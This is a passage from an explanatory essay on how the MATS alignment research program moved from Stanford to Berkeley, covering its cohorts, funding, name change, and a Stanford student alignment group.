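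The second cohort was the first full-scale one. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, 2022) offered successful applicants eight weeks in Berkeley with free housing and office space, and up to $22,000. Its contact address was still at Stanford, but MATS's *Summer 2022* page lists seven mentors, all from OpenAI, MIRI and other outside organizations. Open Philanthropy said the program was partly meant to connect scholars with "the Berkeley alignment research community".

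Open Philanthropy gave more than ten times as much for the third cohort as it had for the pilot. Scholars again spent two months in Berkeley. The organizers advertised 17 mentors, none of them a professor at Stanford or Berkeley. Andrew Critch, who had a part-time post at CHAI, came closest. The program had moved to Berkeley for the city's independent researchers, and the university had little to do with the move.

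By the fourth cohort, the organizers were choosing offices near those researchers. Most scholars worked next to Constellation, the shared workspace downtown, so that mentors and speakers who worked there could easily walk over. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* also describes a career fair with 12 organizations and independent researchers, and three parties that many local safety researchers attended. The organizers asked scholars which employers they wanted to meet, but left out Google DeepMind and Apollo Research because the organizers knew of nobody from either in Berkeley at the time.

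### How the Stanford name disappeared

The program dropped "SERI" from its name in the second half of 2023. *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort* still called it a joint initiative of SERI and BERI, and Open Philanthropy's grant that June named Stanford. *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* (2023), which had deadlines in November, called it "MATS (previously SERI MATS)". For the next cohort, Open Philanthropy described BERI's partner as AI Safety Support and didn't mention Stanford.

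The organizers don't seem to have published a reason for the name change. The simplest explanation is that Stanford no longer contributed much. The founders had left, the mentors and offices were elsewhere, and the money didn't pass through the university. The program may also have wanted a name that didn't suggest a university was responsible for it, or Stanford may have asked for the change.

MATS held its next cohort at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. It became an independent charity in 2024, and its donations have grown a lot since then. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists about $20 million in 2025 from Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). That is nearly as much as Open Philanthropy's recorded spending on CHAI since 2016.

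In the summer of 2026 MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest cohort until then. Most fellows work in Berkeley and the rest in London. MATS's *Summer 2026* page tells applicants that the program is "not formally part of UC Berkeley" and can't give them student cards. MATS also added its first autumn cohort, from September 28 to December 4, as part of a move to three programs a year (*MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, 2026).

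According to *Applying to MATS*, the program has supported more than 500 researchers since 2021, and about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. Many were already heading for the field, so that figure isn't all due to MATS. But most alumni spent a couple of months in Berkeley at the start of their careers, meeting possible employers and collaborators. If the program had stayed at Stanford, some of those connections would have formed around Palo Alto.

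### The students who stayed at Stanford

Gabriel Mukobi tried to build an AI safety group at Stanford itself. He joined the effective altruism club while interested mainly in animal welfare, and came to think AI was more urgent. He led Stanford AI Alignment, which the club's organizers split off in 2022, partly because some members felt that AI was crowding out other causes.

The club had already noticed that students would read enough to decide that AI was the world's most pressing problem, then find that they had neither the skills nor the opportunities to work on it. Mukobi described the same gap in his plan for the group. He proposed to reach students through campus email lists and free food, run a reading group for them, and help the most interested find jobs. He called the group "alignment" partly to distinguish it from the Stanford Center for AI Safety, although he also hoped to borrow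 the center's reputation by affiliating the group with it or with SERI.

Plenty of students were interested. By mid-2023, 100 had completed the group's discussion courses, one of which counted for academic credit. But donors had helped create some of that interest. Open Philanthropy was offering student leaders at various universities up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their groups' expenses. The group's purpose was to help its members get jobs in the field, so even if it succeeded, many of its best members would leave for organizations elsewhere.

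Mukobi told the Washington Post that he dreamed of making Stanford a hub for AI safety but that it lagged behind Berkeley, where younger faculty members were studying alignment. He finished a master's degree at Stanford and, according to his website, planned to start a doctorate at Berkeley under Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song. With four or five years of research ahead of him, he picked the campus with the supervisors he wanted. His choice is better evidence about Berkeley as a university than anything in the history of MATS, though he may have had other reasons for going.

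Edwards said in 2023 that faculty interest at Stanford was growing and that a new postdoctoral fellow would teach a regular computer science course on alignment. But postdoctoral fellows usually can't take on doctoral students.

SERI has since moved back closer to the original class. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's website lists a conference or symposium each year from 2023 to 2026, a study of how one disaster can set off others, and imagined scenarios for human extinction in 2075. The 2026 symposium was about emerging technologies. The *Existential Risks* page on the website of Luby's laboratory lists nuclear war, pandemics, bioterrorism and extreme climate change among SERI's concerns, but does not mention AI. The summer fellowship projects on SERI's site date from 2020 and 2021.

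### Money, mentors and distance

Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for work at Stanford and had itself approached Luby, so a lack of money doesn't explain why MATS left. A shortage of funds did force the organizers to limit the number of scholars in the summer of 2023, but the same grants could have paid for offices in Palo Alto.

The organizers gave a more convincing explanation in 2022, when they wrote that their main constraint was mentors' time. They repeated this in 2023, after accepting only 69 of 461 applicants for the first phase. An experienced researcher who can spare an hour or two a week for a scholar may not want to spend another two hours driving to Stanford and back. It was easier to bring the scholars to the mentors, especially since many scholars came from elsewhere in the country or abroad and had to move anyway.

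It is less clear that Stanford lacked potential mentors. Open Philanthropy has funded alignment research by Percy Liang and Clark Barrett. The organizers may have asked them and been turned down, but there is no public sign of it. Mukobi's group avoided approaching AI professors who didn't already share its concerns, because it worried about its reputation. That was understandable for a student group, but it would have made it harder to win over the faculty Stanford needed.

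Being close to other researchers also seems to have helped, though probably less than having a mentor. In the summer of 2023, 61% of scholars said at least half of the program's value came from their mentor. Others gave more weight to their fellow scholars and the wider Berkeley community, and the organizers suspected this was especially true of those who had arrived with few connections. Scholars rated in-person talks 0.9 points higher out of 10 than video talks. This difference is fairly small and may partly reflect which speakers lived nearby.

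MATS could also work outside Berkeley. In September 2023 its leaders helped found a shared research office in London, according to MATS's *Summer 2023* page. Of the 25 scholars who continued for another four months that fall, 16 worked in London, seven remotely and only two stayed in Berkeley. Stanford might have become another site if someone had gathered enough mentors and researchers there to make the trip across the bay unnecessary.

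The mentors and the community were in the same city, so one program's move isn't enough to separate their effects cleanly. The founders may also have had personal reasons for liking Berkeley that they never wrote down. MATS began five years after CHAI opened, when many alignment researchers already worked in Berkeley, so its move is good evidence of how Berkeley kept attracting people but weak evidence of why the first of them went there.
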